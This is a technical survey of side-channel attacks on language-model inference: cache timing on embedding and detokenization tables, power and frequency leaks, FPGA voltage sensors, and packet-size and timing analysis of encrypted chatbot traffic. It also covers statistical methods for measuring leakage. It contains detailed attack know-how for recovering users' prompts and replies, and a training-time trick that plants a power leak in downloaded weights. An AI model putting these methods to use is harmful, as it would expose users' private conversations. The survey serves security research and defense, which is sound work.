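An attacker who knows which row of the embedding table the model has just read knows the token. The model also feeds every token it generates back through the same table, so the lookups expose the reply as well as the prompt.

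Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Said*, used Flush+Reload to monitor the whole table while llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, answered prompts on a desktop computer. On recent Intel processors the standard method failed at first, with more than five million false detections per second, because the processor identified the attacker's list of addresses and loaded the data in advance. The team prevented this by storing the addresses in a disguised form.

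The researchers used timing to remove the remaining errors. The model generates tokens at a steady rate, while false detections occur at random times, so an extra detection between two expected tokens is probably false, and a gap where a token was expected means one was missed. The researchers trained a language model on simulated data to make these corrections. The prompt was harder to recover because the model looks up all its tokens almost simultaneously, so their order is lost. A second language model put them in order, using the recovered reply as context.

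Measured by the number of character edits, the recovered replies differed from the originals by 5.2% on average, and the recovered prompts by 17.3%. Recovery was much less accurate for long prompts. For prompts of about 180 tokens sent to Llama 3.1 8B, character-level similarity was only 33%, although a measure of similarity in meaning still gave 94%. That measure gives high scores when the words are right but the order is wrong, even though word order can change the meaning, as in "A chased B" and "B chased A".

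Adiletta and Sunar used the same table but watched only a selection of tokens. Watching more tokens covers more of the vocabulary, but the attacker takes longer to return to each one, and its row may have left the cache by then. Watching about 200 tokens at a time worked best in their tests. They recovered up to 40% of the tokens in English text from a single run, and 80% to 90% of an API key, a random string that gives access to a paid service.

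Random keys are easier to recover because they consist of a limited set of unusual tokens. The missing part may also be small enough to guess. The keys tested have 32 hexadecimal digits, so a missing 10% to 20% is roughly three to six digits. If the attacker knows where the gaps are, that leaves between about 4,000 and 17 million possibilities.

Both attacks need a program on the victim's machine, but neither needs administrator rights. The attacker must also share the memory that holds the embedding table, and the CPU must read the table from there. Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Gao and colleagues say that the main programs for running models locally do the embedding step on the CPU by default. Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026), in *Detokenization Leaks*, reply that when a model fits entirely in the graphics card's memory, as is common, the table stays there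 and the leak disappears. They also say that *Spill The Beans* depends on a non-default memory setting. Adiletta and Sunar themselves only suspect that memory shared between the CPU and the graphics card explains their results.

#### A target that stays on the CPU

Weiss and colleagues targeted the last step of text generation because it runs on the CPU in every default installation. The model produces each token as a number, and the program looks up the matching text in a table. The attacker can't share this table, but can share the library code that reads it. The attack uses Flush+Reload on that code to detect when a lookup happens, and Prime+Probe at that moment to see which parts of the cache the lookup affects. Many tokens produce similar cache patterns, so the team grouped the patterns into symbols and trained a language model to turn sequences of symbols into text.

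This attack depends less on the victim's configuration, but the spy program must run on the same physical core as the victim, using the feature that lets one core run two threads at once. It must also profile that particular process, because the table's position in memory changes at every restart. Profiling took about six minutes with 250 specially designed prompts, or three hours with 7,650 ordinary ones.

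| | Gao and colleagues | Adiletta and Sunar | Weiss and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker watches | Whole embedding table | About 200 rows of the embedding table | Table that turns token numbers into text |
| Position | Same machine | Same processor, neighbouring core | Same physical core |
| Memory the attacker must share | Model data | Model data | Library code only |
| Profiling of the victim's process | No | No | Yes |
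| Main result | Replies within 5.2% of the original | 40% of English tokens, 80–90% of a key | 25% to 62% success on the first part of chatbot replies |

The success rates in the last column vary with the model, the software and the computer. On a newer Intel processor they were 38% for Phi-3-mini and 32% for Llama 3. Against a live installation of OpenClaw, a popular AI agent that people run on their own computers, the rate was 30%. Even these rates may overstate how well the attack works. In one example counted as a success, the attack turned a sentence about fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome into one about cyanobacteria and fungi, although the result still mentioned fatigue and sleep problems.

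On a home computer, a malicious program running under the user's own account can often read saved conversations directly, so it has little need to watch the cache. Cache attacks matter more where the operating system blocks that direct access, such as on a server that several employees share.

### Reading power from software

Some processors measure their own power consumption and let programs read the result. Platypus, published in 2021, used Intel's built-in energy meter to recover secrets without a probe. DeepTheft later inferred the architectures of neural networks from CPU power readings. Vendors have since blocked ordinary accounts from reading the meter, as Dizani and colleagues note. Graphics cards may still expose their own meters, as in the experiment by Fu and colleagues.

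Restricting access to the power meter doesn't prevent every leak, because power also affects speed. A processor near its power or temperature limit lowers its clock frequency, and it reaches the limit sooner when the data makes more bits flip. A computation of $c$ cycles at frequency $f$ takes $c/f$ seconds, so three billion cycles take 1.000 seconds at 3.00 GHz and 1.003 seconds at 2.99 GHz. Hertzbleed, a 2022 attack, used such timing differences to detect data-dependent differences in power, even in code that always executes the same number of cycles.

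The method is slow. In the comparison by Dizani and colleagues, Hertzbleed leaks 10.5 bits per hour and *THOR* leaks 76.8. Software updates have replaced the cryptographic libraries that Hertzbleed attacked, but the frequency changes remain. Kalyanapu and colleagues found that switching off Turbo Boost, which raises the clock speed when there is power to spare, stops Hertzbleed but has no effect on GATEBLEED. A third method, Collide+Power, combined power measurements with older processor flaws and leaked 4.82 bits per hour. Patches now block it on modern Xeon servers.

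### Sensors on a shared programmable chip

The sensor that Etim and colleagues built inside a shared FPGA works because every circuit on the chip uses the same power supply. When the victim's circuit switches many transistors at once, the supply voltage dips slightly across the chip, and signals travel more slowly until it recovers. The attacker sends a signal down a chain of simple circuits and records how far it gets in one clock cycle. A shorter distance means a lower voltage and therefore more activity in the victim's circuit.

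Meyers (2026), in *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators*, used such sensors to recover several kinds of secret, including a network's folding, which is how many neurons take turns on the same piece of hardware. For example, a layer of 64 neurons on 16 processing units needs four passes, and the number and length of these passes affect the power trace. Knowing the folding helps an attacker interpret the rest of the signal. Meyers criticises earlier studies for using simplified designs that ignored it.

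Meyers also used generative models to reconstruct images and audio from the voltage readings, and reports that the attacks kept working under different operating conditions and on different copies of the hardware. As with the images recovered by Etim and colleagues, generative models can add plausible detail that wasn't in the signal.

In another experiment, where the attacker could influence the network's training, Meyers added a term to the training objective that rewarded a stronger link between the network's computation and its power consumption. A sensor on the same chip could then be used to recover the trained network's output labels, without any change to the victim's hardware. A customer who downloads weights trained by someone else could therefore install the leak unknowingly.

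All of these attacks require the attacker's circuit to share a chip or power supply with the victim's. Cloud providers currently give each customer a whole FPGA, which keeps another customer's sensor off the chip. This doesn't protect a customer whose own design includes an untrustworthy supplier's circuit.

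## Packet sizes and timing in encrypted language-model traffic

An internet provider, a government or a stranger on the same café Wi-Fi can record the size and arrival time of every encrypted packet in a chatbot's reply, without an account with the chatbot's provider or a program on its servers. In 2024 and 2025, researchers used such recordings to reconstruct sentences, identify which of 50 medical questions a user had asked and pick out conversations about a chosen topic. Several chatbot providers have since disguised their packet sizes, which makes the attacks less accurate but doesn't stop them. Finding a rare topic in ordinary traffic is also much harder than the reported accuracies suggest.

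### What encryption leaves visible

Most chatbots stream their replies, which means that the server sends each token, or each small group of tokens, as soon as the model has produced it. TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, makes the text unreadable but preserves its length. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, give the relation as

$$\text{size(ciphertext)} = \text{size(plaintext)} + C$$

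where $C$ is a small constant. If one message is three bytes longer than another, so is its encrypted version.

Packet sizes and the intervals between packets leak information for different reasons. Sizes depend mostly on the message format. A server that sends tokens one by one reveals their lengths even if the model takes the same time to generate each one, but it could hide the lengths by padding every message to the same size. Intervals depend on how long the model takes and on network delays, so they are a side channel of the computation itself, and padding can't hide them.

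The two kinds of leak overlap when a server sends everything the model produced in one step as one packet, because the packet's size then shows how much that step produced.

### Reconstructing text from token lengths

Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, described the token-length attack in March 2024. (*Detokenization Leaks*, the 2026 cache attack, is a separate paper whose first author is also named Weiss.) At the time, ChatGPT's website sent the whole reply so far with each new token, so the length of token $i$ was the difference between successive message sizes:

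$$t_i = |m_i| - |m_{i-1}|$$

The reply "I need more details about your rash." has eight tokens, with lengths of 1, 5, 5, 8, 6, 5, 5 and 1, counting the space before each word. If each message contains the whole reply so far plus 100 bytes of other data, the eavesdropper sees sizes of 101, 106, 111, 119, 125, 130, 135 and 136, and recovers the lengths by subtraction.

Many sentences share the same sequence of token lengths. Even a sentence with two unknown nouns, one of four letters and one of five, has nearly 800,000 grammatical completions. The team therefore trained a language model to translate lengths into text, using more than half a million GPT-4 replies as examples. One-character tokens are almost always punctuation, so the attack used them to divide the reply into rough sentences. The attack reconstructed the first sentence, then used each reconstructed sentence as context for the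 next.

The attack identified the topic of 55% of first sentences and reconstructed 29% almost exactly. For whole replies, the figures fell to 38% and 5%. First sentences are easier because chatbots often open with stock phrases. The test for topic was lenient, requiring a similarity score of only 0.5 between the original and the reconstruction. One reconstruction that passed was about alcohol and sleep patterns, while the original was about alcohol and liver function.

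Those figures come from clean lists of lengths. On captured traffic, the attack succeeded on 38% of first sentences from ChatGPT's website, 41% from Microsoft's Copilot and 18% from OpenAI's programming interface, which sent tokens in pairs. Weiss and colleagues found 11 of 16 services vulnerable and three more possibly vulnerable.

### How speculative decoding appears in traffic

A large model has to generate its tokens one at a time, but it can check a proposed sequence much faster because it can score several tokens in one pass. Speculative decoding takes advantage of this:

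1. A small, cheap model drafts several tokens.
2. The large model checks them all at once.
3. The system keeps the drafted tokens up to the first one the large model rejects, and the large model supplies the next token itself.
4. The process repeats from there.

Suppose the small model drafts four tokens per round, and the large model accepts four in the first round, none in the second and two in the third. The rounds then produce five, one and three tokens. If the server sends each token separately, the eavesdropper sees a burst of five packets, a pause, a single packet, another pause and a burst of three. If it sends each round as one packet, the eavesdropper sees a large packet, a small one and a medium one.

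The pattern depends on the text because some tokens are easier to guess than others. A small model can predict what follows "1, 2, 3" but not the next number in a random list.

### Timing attacks on commercial chatbots

In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) tested five public implementations of speculative decoding and similar methods. From timing alone, they could tell whether a user was asking for medical advice or help with programming in 89.5% to 99.8% of conversations, depending on the method. These conversations had several turns, and accuracy rose with each turn.

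Commercial models showed the same kind of variation. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 took the same time to answer easy and hard requests, while the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo answered easy ones twice as fast as hard ones. The attack became more accurate with each release.

Carlini and Nasr's attack at first distinguished two known prompts to Claude 3 Opus with only 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, because Claude's server sometimes put several tokens in one packet. But each token added about 150 bytes, so they could work out how many tokens a packet held from its size. Once they corrected the timings for this, accuracy rose to 100%.

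On ChatGPT's website, the attack used packet sizes and the intervals between packets. It distinguished medical from programming questions with 79% accuracy for GPT-4 and 82% for GPT-4o. It identified which of ten languages a reply was in 49% of the time for GPT-4 and 48% for GPT-4o.

An attacker also has to keep the classifier up to date. Over a month, a classifier trained on the first day kept working on Claude, became gradually less accurate on GPT-4, and suddenly fell to chance accuracy on GPT-3.5, probably because OpenAI had changed how it served the model.

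A stronger attacker can add text to the victim's prompt without seeing the reply, as a malicious app built on someone else's model might. Carlini and Nasr used this access to learn the digits of a secret number in the prompt. They searched for a wording of the question "does the number start with this digit?" that confused the small model but not the large one. The small model always answered "no", so when the right answer was "yes", the large model rejected the draft and the second token arrived late. With the best wording, they could tell 97% of the time whether a guess was right. They demonstrated this attack only on open models.

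### Acceptance patterns in packet sizes

Network delays distort the intervals between packets but not their sizes, so Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) inferred the acceptance pattern from packet sizes in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*. They recorded up to 30 replies to each of 50 questions about diseases and trained a classifier to identify which question had produced a new reply. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time.

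| Method | Where the drafts come from | Accuracy at temperature 0.3 | Accuracy at temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REST | A store of past conversations | 100% | 99.6% |
| BiLD | A smaller model | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| LADE | The model's own earlier output | 91.6% | 61.2% |
| EAGLE | The large model's internal features | 77.6% | 24.0% |

The EAGLE figures come from a rented cloud server more than 1,500 miles from the user. On the same traffic at temperature 0.3, a classifier that used only intervals was right 14.4% of the time.

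The high figures require the attacker to know the exact wording of all 50 questions. When the team rephrased the questions after training, accuracy fell to at most 40% for REST and about 20% for BiLD and LADE. In another test, they trained the classifier on a separate list of common diseases and counted a prediction as correct if the predicted disease had similar symptoms to the actual one. The classifier was right 23% to 36% of the time, compared with 6% for random guessing.

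Wei and colleagues also tested their attack against padding every token to the same size, the obvious defense against the token-length attack. Padding hides each token's length but not how many tokens a packet contains. At temperature 0.3, the attack was still about 80% accurate on BiLD and 40% to 50% accurate on LADE. The remaining leak comes from the computation, though the attacker observes it through packet sizes.

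Users can exploit speculative decoding too. With REST, any group of tokens that arrives together must appear in the store of past conversations. By prompting the model repeatedly and watching for such groups, the team extracted about 200,000 distinct sequences from the store in three hours.

### Whisper Leak

The attacks above try to recover text or match a question to a short list. McDonald and Bar Or, both at Microsoft, tested whether an eavesdropper could pick out one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering, from general traffic. They wrote 100 versions of a question on that topic with a language model's help and sent each one 100 times. For background traffic, they used 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They inserted extra spaces at random so that prefix caching wouldn't affect the timings.

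The study tested 28 language models and trained three types of classifier on packet sizes and the intervals between packets: decision trees (LightGBM), a recurrent neural network (LSTM) and an adapted version of the language model BERT. The test set used 20 versions of the question that weren't in the training data.

The study's main metric is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which averages precision over all levels of recall. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of sensitive conversations that set off an alarm. A stricter threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and guessing scores about 50% in this study because about half the test conversations were sensitive.

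The table gives each model's best score, grouped by hosting company. The fourth column is the projected precision if there were 10,000 other conversations for each sensitive one and the attacker settled for catching 20% of the sensitive ones.

| Host | Models | AUPRC | Projected precision at 20% recall | Tokens per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2 | 99.9–100% | 100% | 1 |
| xAI | 2 | 99.0–99.9% | 100% | 1 |
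| Alibaba | 2 | 99.0–99.1% | 100% | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 98.3–99.4% | 100% | 1 |
| Groq | 2 | 97.6–99.7% | 100% | 1 |
| Lambda | 2 | 97.7–97.8% | 100% | 1 |
| OpenAI | 4 | 97.1–98.9% | 100% | 1 |
| Microsoft | 6 | 76.9–99.9% | 0.1–100% | 1 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 91.2% | 1.2% | 6 |
| Google | 3 | 81.9–84.0% | 0.2–1.0% | 18–56 |
| Amazon | 2 | 71.2–77.5% | 0.1% | 1–2.2 |

For the most exposed models, nearly all the information came from packet sizes, so the leak was mainly from the message format. On Mistral Large, the LSTM scored 100% from sizes alone and 64% from the intervals between packets alone. On Google's models, which sent many tokens per message, intervals were at least as informative as sizes.

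The host also matters, as GPT-4o mini scored 98.6% on OpenAI's servers and 93.4% on Microsoft's. The number of tokens per message doesn't fully explain the differences, since Alibaba's models scored 99% with about four tokens per message, while Amazon's had the lowest scores with one or two.

### Rare topics and false alarms

As with membership inference, most alarms can be false when the target is rare, and few conversations are about money laundering. If a share $b$ of conversations is sensitive, the classifier's recall is $r$ and its false-positive rate is $f$, then

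$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,r}{b\,r + (1-b)\,f}$$

Suppose an eavesdropper watches a million conversations, of which 100 (one in 10,000) are sensitive. A classifier with 20% recall flags 20 of them. A false-positive rate of 0.01% adds about 100 false alarms, so only about 17% of alarms are correct. At a false-positive rate of 0.0001%, there is about one false alarm, and about 95% of alarms are correct.

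Accuracy on balanced data hides this difference:

| Recall | False-positive rate | Accuracy on balanced data | Precision on balanced data | Precision at one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 99% | 99% | 1% |
| 20% | 0.01% | 60% | 99.95% | 17% |
| 20% | 0.0001% | 60% | Almost 100% | 95% |

The classifier in the first row performs best on balanced data, but 99% of its alarms would be wrong in real traffic. The other two are equally accurate on balanced data, but an eavesdropper could act on the alarms of only one.

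McDonald and Bar Or rightly projected their results to rare topics, but their test set was too small to support a precision of 100%. The published figures are consistent with a test set of about 2,340 background questions, a fifth of the total. For OpenAI's o1-mini, the projected precision falls from 100% at 20% recall to 10.5% at 50% recall, and a single false alarm in 2,340 questions would produce the lower figure. A figure of 100% therefore means that the classifier raised no false alarms in the test.

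If a classifier makes no mistakes on $n$ questions, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. For 2,340 questions that is 0.13%, which would mean a precision of 1.5% at 20% recall. Even a perfect result on all 11,716 background questions would show only that precision is at least about 7%. Confirming a rate of 0.0001% would take about three million background conversations without a false alarm. The paper advises reading these projections conservatively.

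The attack is more useful against someone already under suspicion. If one in ten of a person's conversations is about the topic, 99.6% of the alarms from the classifier with a 0.01% false-positive rate are correct. An eavesdropper can also wait for several alarms about the same person. More training data would also help. McDonald and Bar Or collected about 121,000 conversations with GPT-4o, and the scores kept rising as they added data.

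### Padding, grouping and injected packets

A provider can add random text to each message, send tokens in groups, or insert fake packets between the real ones. McDonald and Bar Or measured all three fixes on GPT-4o mini, which was unusually resistant to them. They tested adding random text on Microsoft's live service and simulated the other two.

| Fix | AUPRC before | AUPRC after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
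| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Extra data in every message |
| Groups of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in larger steps |
| Injected packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Sending tokens in groups of five removed most of the risk for most of the models tested. Injecting packets lowered the score of an attack that used only packet sizes by about 17 points for DeepSeek R1 and 18 for Grok 3 mini, but didn't help for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

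The seemingly small reductions in the table may matter a great deal for rare topics. In the main experiment, Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini had an AUPRC of 93.4%, close to the scores after the fixes, but its projected precision at 20% recall was only 1.5%. McDonald and Bar Or likewise judge that random padding probably makes the attack too weak to be a practical risk, at least with current techniques.

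Random padding is weaker than constant padding because its effect partly averages out. If a server adds between 0 and 48 random bytes to each message, the uncertainty in one token's length is about 14 bytes, more than the length of most tokens. But over 400 messages, the uncertainty in the average length falls to about 0.7 bytes.

Wei and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their own attack. Padding of up to 48 bytes cut the attack's accuracy from 66% to 4% for LADE and from 49% to 5% for BiLD, but only from 100% to 27% for REST. Padding every packet to 1,024 bytes reduced accuracy for all three to roughly the level of guessing, but required 230 times as much data. That figure includes only the text. In a service that already wraps each token in about 150 bytes of other data, as Claude's did, the same padding would make packets about eight times larger. Combining the tokens from 20 rounds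 added no data, but delayed the text and left accuracy at 52% for REST.

None of these fixes fully hides the intervals. To hide them, Carlini and Nasr propose sending a message at fixed intervals, with one token in it or, if no token is ready, nothing. Sending one every 80 milliseconds adds less than 10% to the traffic and delays each token by 4 to 13 milliseconds. Sending one every 10 milliseconds causes almost no delay but increases traffic by 50% to 300%. The messages must also be the same size, and the length of the whole stream still reveals roughly how long the reply is.

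Cloudflare introduced random padding in 2024 in response to the token-length attack. After McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025, OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined or never replied. Google, Anthropic and Alibaba already grouped tokens, probably to reduce the number of messages rather than for security. All the per-host scores in the Whisper Leak study predate the fixes.

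### Later tests

*NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined seven common ways of deploying a chatbot, including some with padding or grouping, and found only one fully defended. The attacker first uses the same application as the victim to build a database of conversations and their traffic. The attack then finds the entries most similar to the victim's traffic and has a language model write a conversation that fits both those entries and the traffic. On medical and legal applications, it recovered an average of about 70% of the information in each conversation. The study counted a reconstruction as successful at 50% similarity, and the attacker knew in advance that the subject was medicine or law, which makes the task much easier than reading arbitrary conversations.

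Zhang and colleagues report that OpenAI padded its web chat but not its API. This is hard to reconcile with the August 2025 fix, since the change McDonald and Bar Or cite for it was to OpenAI's developer library. The two teams may have checked at different times.

A larger study, *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, September 2026), recorded 60,000 interactions with ten models. Its classifier identified the model with 97.7% accuracy. From the replies alone, it identified which of six kinds of task the user had set, such as summarising or writing code, 67.4% of the time (the abstract gives 76.7%). The prompts were new to the classifier, but there were only 60 in total, ten of each kind. The study doesn't settle whether the commercial fixes work, because it used open models on a research server.

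The most useful features for identifying the model described bursts, which are runs of packets in the same direction. These features combine size and timing, and on their own they worked almost as well as all the features together. Pouryousef and colleagues conclude that hiding only packet sizes or only the intervals between packets leaves the main signal in place. The size of the user's request alone identified the kind of task 52% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing, and padding the reply does not hide it.

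AI agents reveal more to an eavesdropper because they call a model repeatedly during one job. In the same study, teams of two to five agents worked on ten kinds of task, and the classifier identified the task with about 85% accuracy. With all size information removed, it was still right 54% to 59% of the time, so padding alone wouldn't conceal what the agents were doing. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) considers traffic analysis as a way for companies to find unauthorised agents on their own networks. It notes that the observer needs a recording point on the network path and a trained model for each agent and provider, and that the result is only a probability.

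## Measuring leakage

Standaert (2018), in *How (not) to Use Welch's T-test in Side-Channel Security Evaluations*, divides leakage evaluation into detection, modelling and exploitation. Detection tests whether the signal depends on the data and gives a yes or no. Modelling estimates how many bits each trace reveals. Exploitation measures how much effort an attacker needs to recover the secret and gives a success rate. Detection takes the least work, but a modest attack can still recover the secret from a device that passes a detection test.

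### Testing whether the signal depends on the data

Leakage assessment detects a dependence with a statistical test, so nobody has to carry out an attack. The standard method is Test Vector Leakage Assessment (TVLA). Goodwill, Jun and colleagues (2015), in *A testing methodology for side-channel resistance validation*, proposed it for cryptographic chips in a paper they first presented in 2011. They wanted a test that a laboratory could finish within hours, without expert knowledge of attacks. The main version works as follows:

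1. Keep the key fixed. Record one group of traces with the same input every time and another group with random inputs.
2. Alternate between the two groups while recording, so that a slow drift in temperature affects both equally.
3. At every moment in the trace, calculate Welch's t, a standard measure of the difference between two averages.
4. Repeat the calculation on a second, independent set of traces. The device fails if t is above 4.5 at the same moment in both sets, or below −4.5 in both.

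For groups A and B, the formula is

$$t = \frac{\bar X_A - \bar X_B}{\sqrt{\dfrac{S_A^2}{N_A} + \dfrac{S_B^2}{N_B}}}$$

where $\bar X$ is a group's average signal at that moment, $S$ its standard deviation and $N$ the number of traces. The denominator estimates how much the difference between the averages would fluctuate by chance. If the signal doesn't depend on the input, t falls outside ±4.5 at a given moment only about 6.8 times in a million.

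Goodwill and colleagues tried the method on three devices running the AES cipher. An unprotected smart card reached a t of 74.9 after four minutes of recording, and an unprotected FPGA board reached 190 after 50 minutes. The third device had countermeasures and passed every test the team ran, with a highest value of 3.94, but they couldn't run the fixed-versus-random test because it didn't allow repeated operations with the same key and data.

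For a given leak, t grows with the square root of the number of traces, so a larger t doesn't mean a leakier device. At the recording rates in the paper, the team had about 2,900 traces from the smart card and 60,000 from the FPGA board. The smart card would have reached a t of about 340 with 60,000 traces.

The threshold of 4.5 limits false alarms but not missed leaks. *POLARIS* (2025), a paper on reducing power leakage, confuses the two when it describes an implementation that stays within the threshold as "protected with 99.999% confidence". Goodwill and colleagues had used that figure for the confidence that a leak is real when a device fails the test.

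### How a pass depends on effort

Suppose a leak shifts the average signal by 0.02 standard deviations. With $n$ traces in each group, the expected value of t is

$$t \approx 0.02\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}$$

| Traces per group | Expected t | Chance of crossing 4.5 in one run |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 2.2 | 1% |
| 50,000 | 3.2 | 9% |
| 101,000 | 4.5 | 50% |
| 189,000 | 6.1 | 95% |

The device is the same in every row, and only the number of traces the evaluator collects changes. An evaluator who stops at 25,000 traces will almost always pass the device.

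The remedy is to decide in advance how small a leak the test should find. Whitnall and Oswald, in *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825*, a study of an international standard based on TVLA, give the total number of traces for both groups as

$$N = \frac{4\,(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2}{d^2}$$

Here $d$ is the difference between the averages, measured in standard deviations, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is the detection threshold, and $z_\beta$ sets the chance of missing the leak (1.645 for a 5% chance). With a threshold of 4.5, a $d$ of 0.02 and a 5% chance of missing the leak, the formula gives a total of about 378,000 traces, as shown in the last row of the table.

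To find out which differences matter in practice, Whitnall and Oswald attacked AES on three chips and recorded the effect size wherever an attack worked. The smallest effects were between 0.04 and 0.06. Better-protected hardware can leak much less and still be vulnerable, since other researchers have broken such devices with up to 500 million traces. Whitnall and Oswald therefore suggest that evaluators also consider effects of 0.001. Detecting an effect that small with a threshold of 4.5 and a 5% chance of missing it takes about 151 million traces.

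TVLA can miss some leaks no matter how many traces are collected. Basic TVLA tests each moment separately, so it can miss a leak that appears only when an attacker combines two moments. The choice of fixed input can also hide a leak. If the signal follows the Hamming weight, a fixed byte of 15 (00001111 in binary) contributes four ones, which is also the average for random bytes. The fixed and random groups then have the same average signal at that step, even though the step leaks.

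### A leak outside the average

The t-test can also miss a leak that changes the signal's distribution without changing its average. Suppose a chip draws exactly 10 units of current for one input, and either 9 or 11 at random for another. The current averages 10 for both inputs, so t stays near zero however many traces the evaluator records, even though a single reading identifies the input.

Mikulec, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Beyond TVLA*, propose the two-sample Anderson–Darling test for neural networks, because it compares whole distributions. The evaluator puts the $n$ readings from each group into one list and sorts them. Let $M_i$ be the number of readings from the first group among the lowest $i$. If the groups have the same distribution, $M_i$ should be close to $i/2$ all the way up the list. The statistic adds up the squared departures from this:

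$$A^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{2n-1} \frac{(2M_i - i)^2}{i\,(2n-i)}$$

The denominator is smallest at the two ends of the list, which gives extra weight to unusually low and high readings. When the groups do not differ, $A^2$ averages 1. Mikulec and colleagues calculated that it then exceeds 11.18 about 6.8 times in a million, so a threshold of 11.18 has the same false-alarm rate as the usual threshold for $t$.

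*Leakage Detection with the x2-Test* (Moradi, Richter and colleagues, 2018) looked for leakage with the chi-squared test, which sorts readings into bins and compares the counts. Mikulec and colleagues later tried the test with between 5 and 50 bins and found that the number of bins that made it most sensitive varied between experiments. The Anderson–Darling test doesn't use bins, so there is no number to choose.

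#### The experiment

The target was a network that classifies handwritten digits with 98.03% accuracy. The team ran only the first neuron of the network's first hidden layer on an ARM Cortex-M4 microcontroller. This neuron multiplies 784 pixel values by 784 weights in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. The program shuffles the multiplications on every run, so an attacker doesn't know when the chip uses a given weight.

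Mikulec and colleagues held 783 pixels constant and varied the first. In two of their four settings, one group of traces had a fixed value for that pixel and the other had random values. In the other two, each group had its own fixed value. They alternated between the groups and recorded 25,000 traces for each.

In a representative fixed-versus-random setting, the t-statistic stayed below 4.5 throughout the trace, while the Anderson–Darling statistic, $A^2$, exceeded 11.18 at three time points. With about 20,000 or more traces per group, $A^2$ stayed above its threshold at some point in the trace in all four settings, while the largest t mostly stayed close to 4.5.

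#### Could chance explain it?

The team tested 108,300 time points. At a rate of 6.8 false alarms in a million, they should expect

$$108{,}300 \times 6.8 \times 10^{-6} \approx 0.7$$

false alarms in each setting if the points are independent. Noise alone would then produce at least one about 52% of the time, and three or more about 4% of the time. A largest t of around 4.5 is therefore just what a trace with no leak would give.

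Neighbouring points in a power trace are not independent, so false alarms may also cluster, which makes three of them more likely than the 4% suggests. All four settings crossed the threshold, which is weak evidence that the leakage is real. If each had a 52% chance of crossing by luck, all four would do so about 7% of the time. The statistic also rose further above its threshold as traces accumulated, which noise would not be expected to do.

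Goodwill and colleagues require a second run, which would have been more convincing. The chance that two independent runs both give an Anderson–Darling false alarm at the same point, anywhere in the trace, is about five in a million. Mikulec and colleagues do not report repeating any setting, so much of the evidence comes from the attack they tried next.

#### The follow-up attack

The attack also matters because a difference between the two groups may reveal nothing about the weight. Both groups used the same weight, so a difference shows that the signal depends on the pixel. The chip could produce that difference just by loading the pixel from memory.

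Mikulec and colleagues took the two most prominent peaks of the Anderson–Darling statistic that were at least 5,000 samples apart. (They don't say whether both were among the three points above the threshold.) They multiplied the signals at these two points and ran a correlation analysis on 50,000 traces with random values of the first pixel. For comparison, they did the same with the two most prominent peaks of t.

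The target was the weight's exponent, the eight bits of a floating-point number that set its size to within a factor of two. The correct exponent was 123, so the weight's magnitude lies between 1/16 and 1/8. With the points from the Anderson–Darling test, the correct exponent rose in the ranking as traces accumulated and finished first. With the points from the t-test, it stayed lower in the ranking.

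This is modest evidence that the new test found a usable leak. The team assumed that the attacker knows the weight is between −0.5 and 0.5, and tested values in steps of 0.0001. Only 14 exponents occur in that range, and one in eight candidate weights has the correct exponent, so noise would rank that exponent first perhaps one time in ten. The team averaged the ranks over ten random orderings of the traces, but these contain the same data once all 50,000 traces are included, so the final success is a single result for one weight on one board.

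### How much each trace reveals

Because t grows with the number of traces, it can't measure how much a single trace reveals. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) can. For a signal $L$ and a secret value $x$, it is

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_x\big(\mathrm{E}[L \mid x]\big)}{\mathrm{E}_x\big(\mathrm{Var}[L \mid x]\big)}$$

The numerator of the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the variance of the average signal across secret values. The denominator is the variance of the signal when the secret is fixed. In the earlier example, a chip draws 10 units on average for the value A and 11 for B, with a standard deviation of 2. If A and B are equally common, the averages have a variance of 0.25 and the noise has a variance of 4, so the SNR is 0.0625.

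Measured signal-to-noise ratios (SNRs) vary widely even within one program. Bronchain and Standaert (2020), in *Side-Channel Countermeasures' Dissection and the Limits of Closed Source Security Evaluations*, studied a protected AES program and found an SNR above 200 for one temporary secret and roughly 0.1 for several others. They correctly identified the high-SNR secret from a single trace in each of 200,000 attempts.

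The SNR is easy to compute and shows an attacker which moments to use, but like the t-test it considers only averages. Mutual information covers every kind of dependence. It measures how many bits of uncertainty about the secret an observer loses by seeing the signal:

$$I(X;L) = H(X) - H(X \mid L)$$

Here $H(X)$ is the uncertainty before the measurement and $H(X \mid L)$ is the average uncertainty after it. If the leak shifts the average and the noise is Gaussian, the mutual information is at most $\tfrac12 \log_2(1 + \mathrm{SNR})$. For the chip in the example, that is about 0.044 bits per trace.

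de Chérisey, Guilley and colleagues (2019), in *Best Information is Most Successful*, use mutual information to set a minimum on the number of traces that any attack needs. An attacker who wants to choose correctly between A and B 99% of the time has to gain about 0.92 bits. At 0.044 bits per trace, this takes at least 21 traces. The best attack on this chip, which averages the readings, actually needs about 87. The minimum is loose here, but it also holds for attacks that nobody has invented yet, which a list of failed attacks can't offer.

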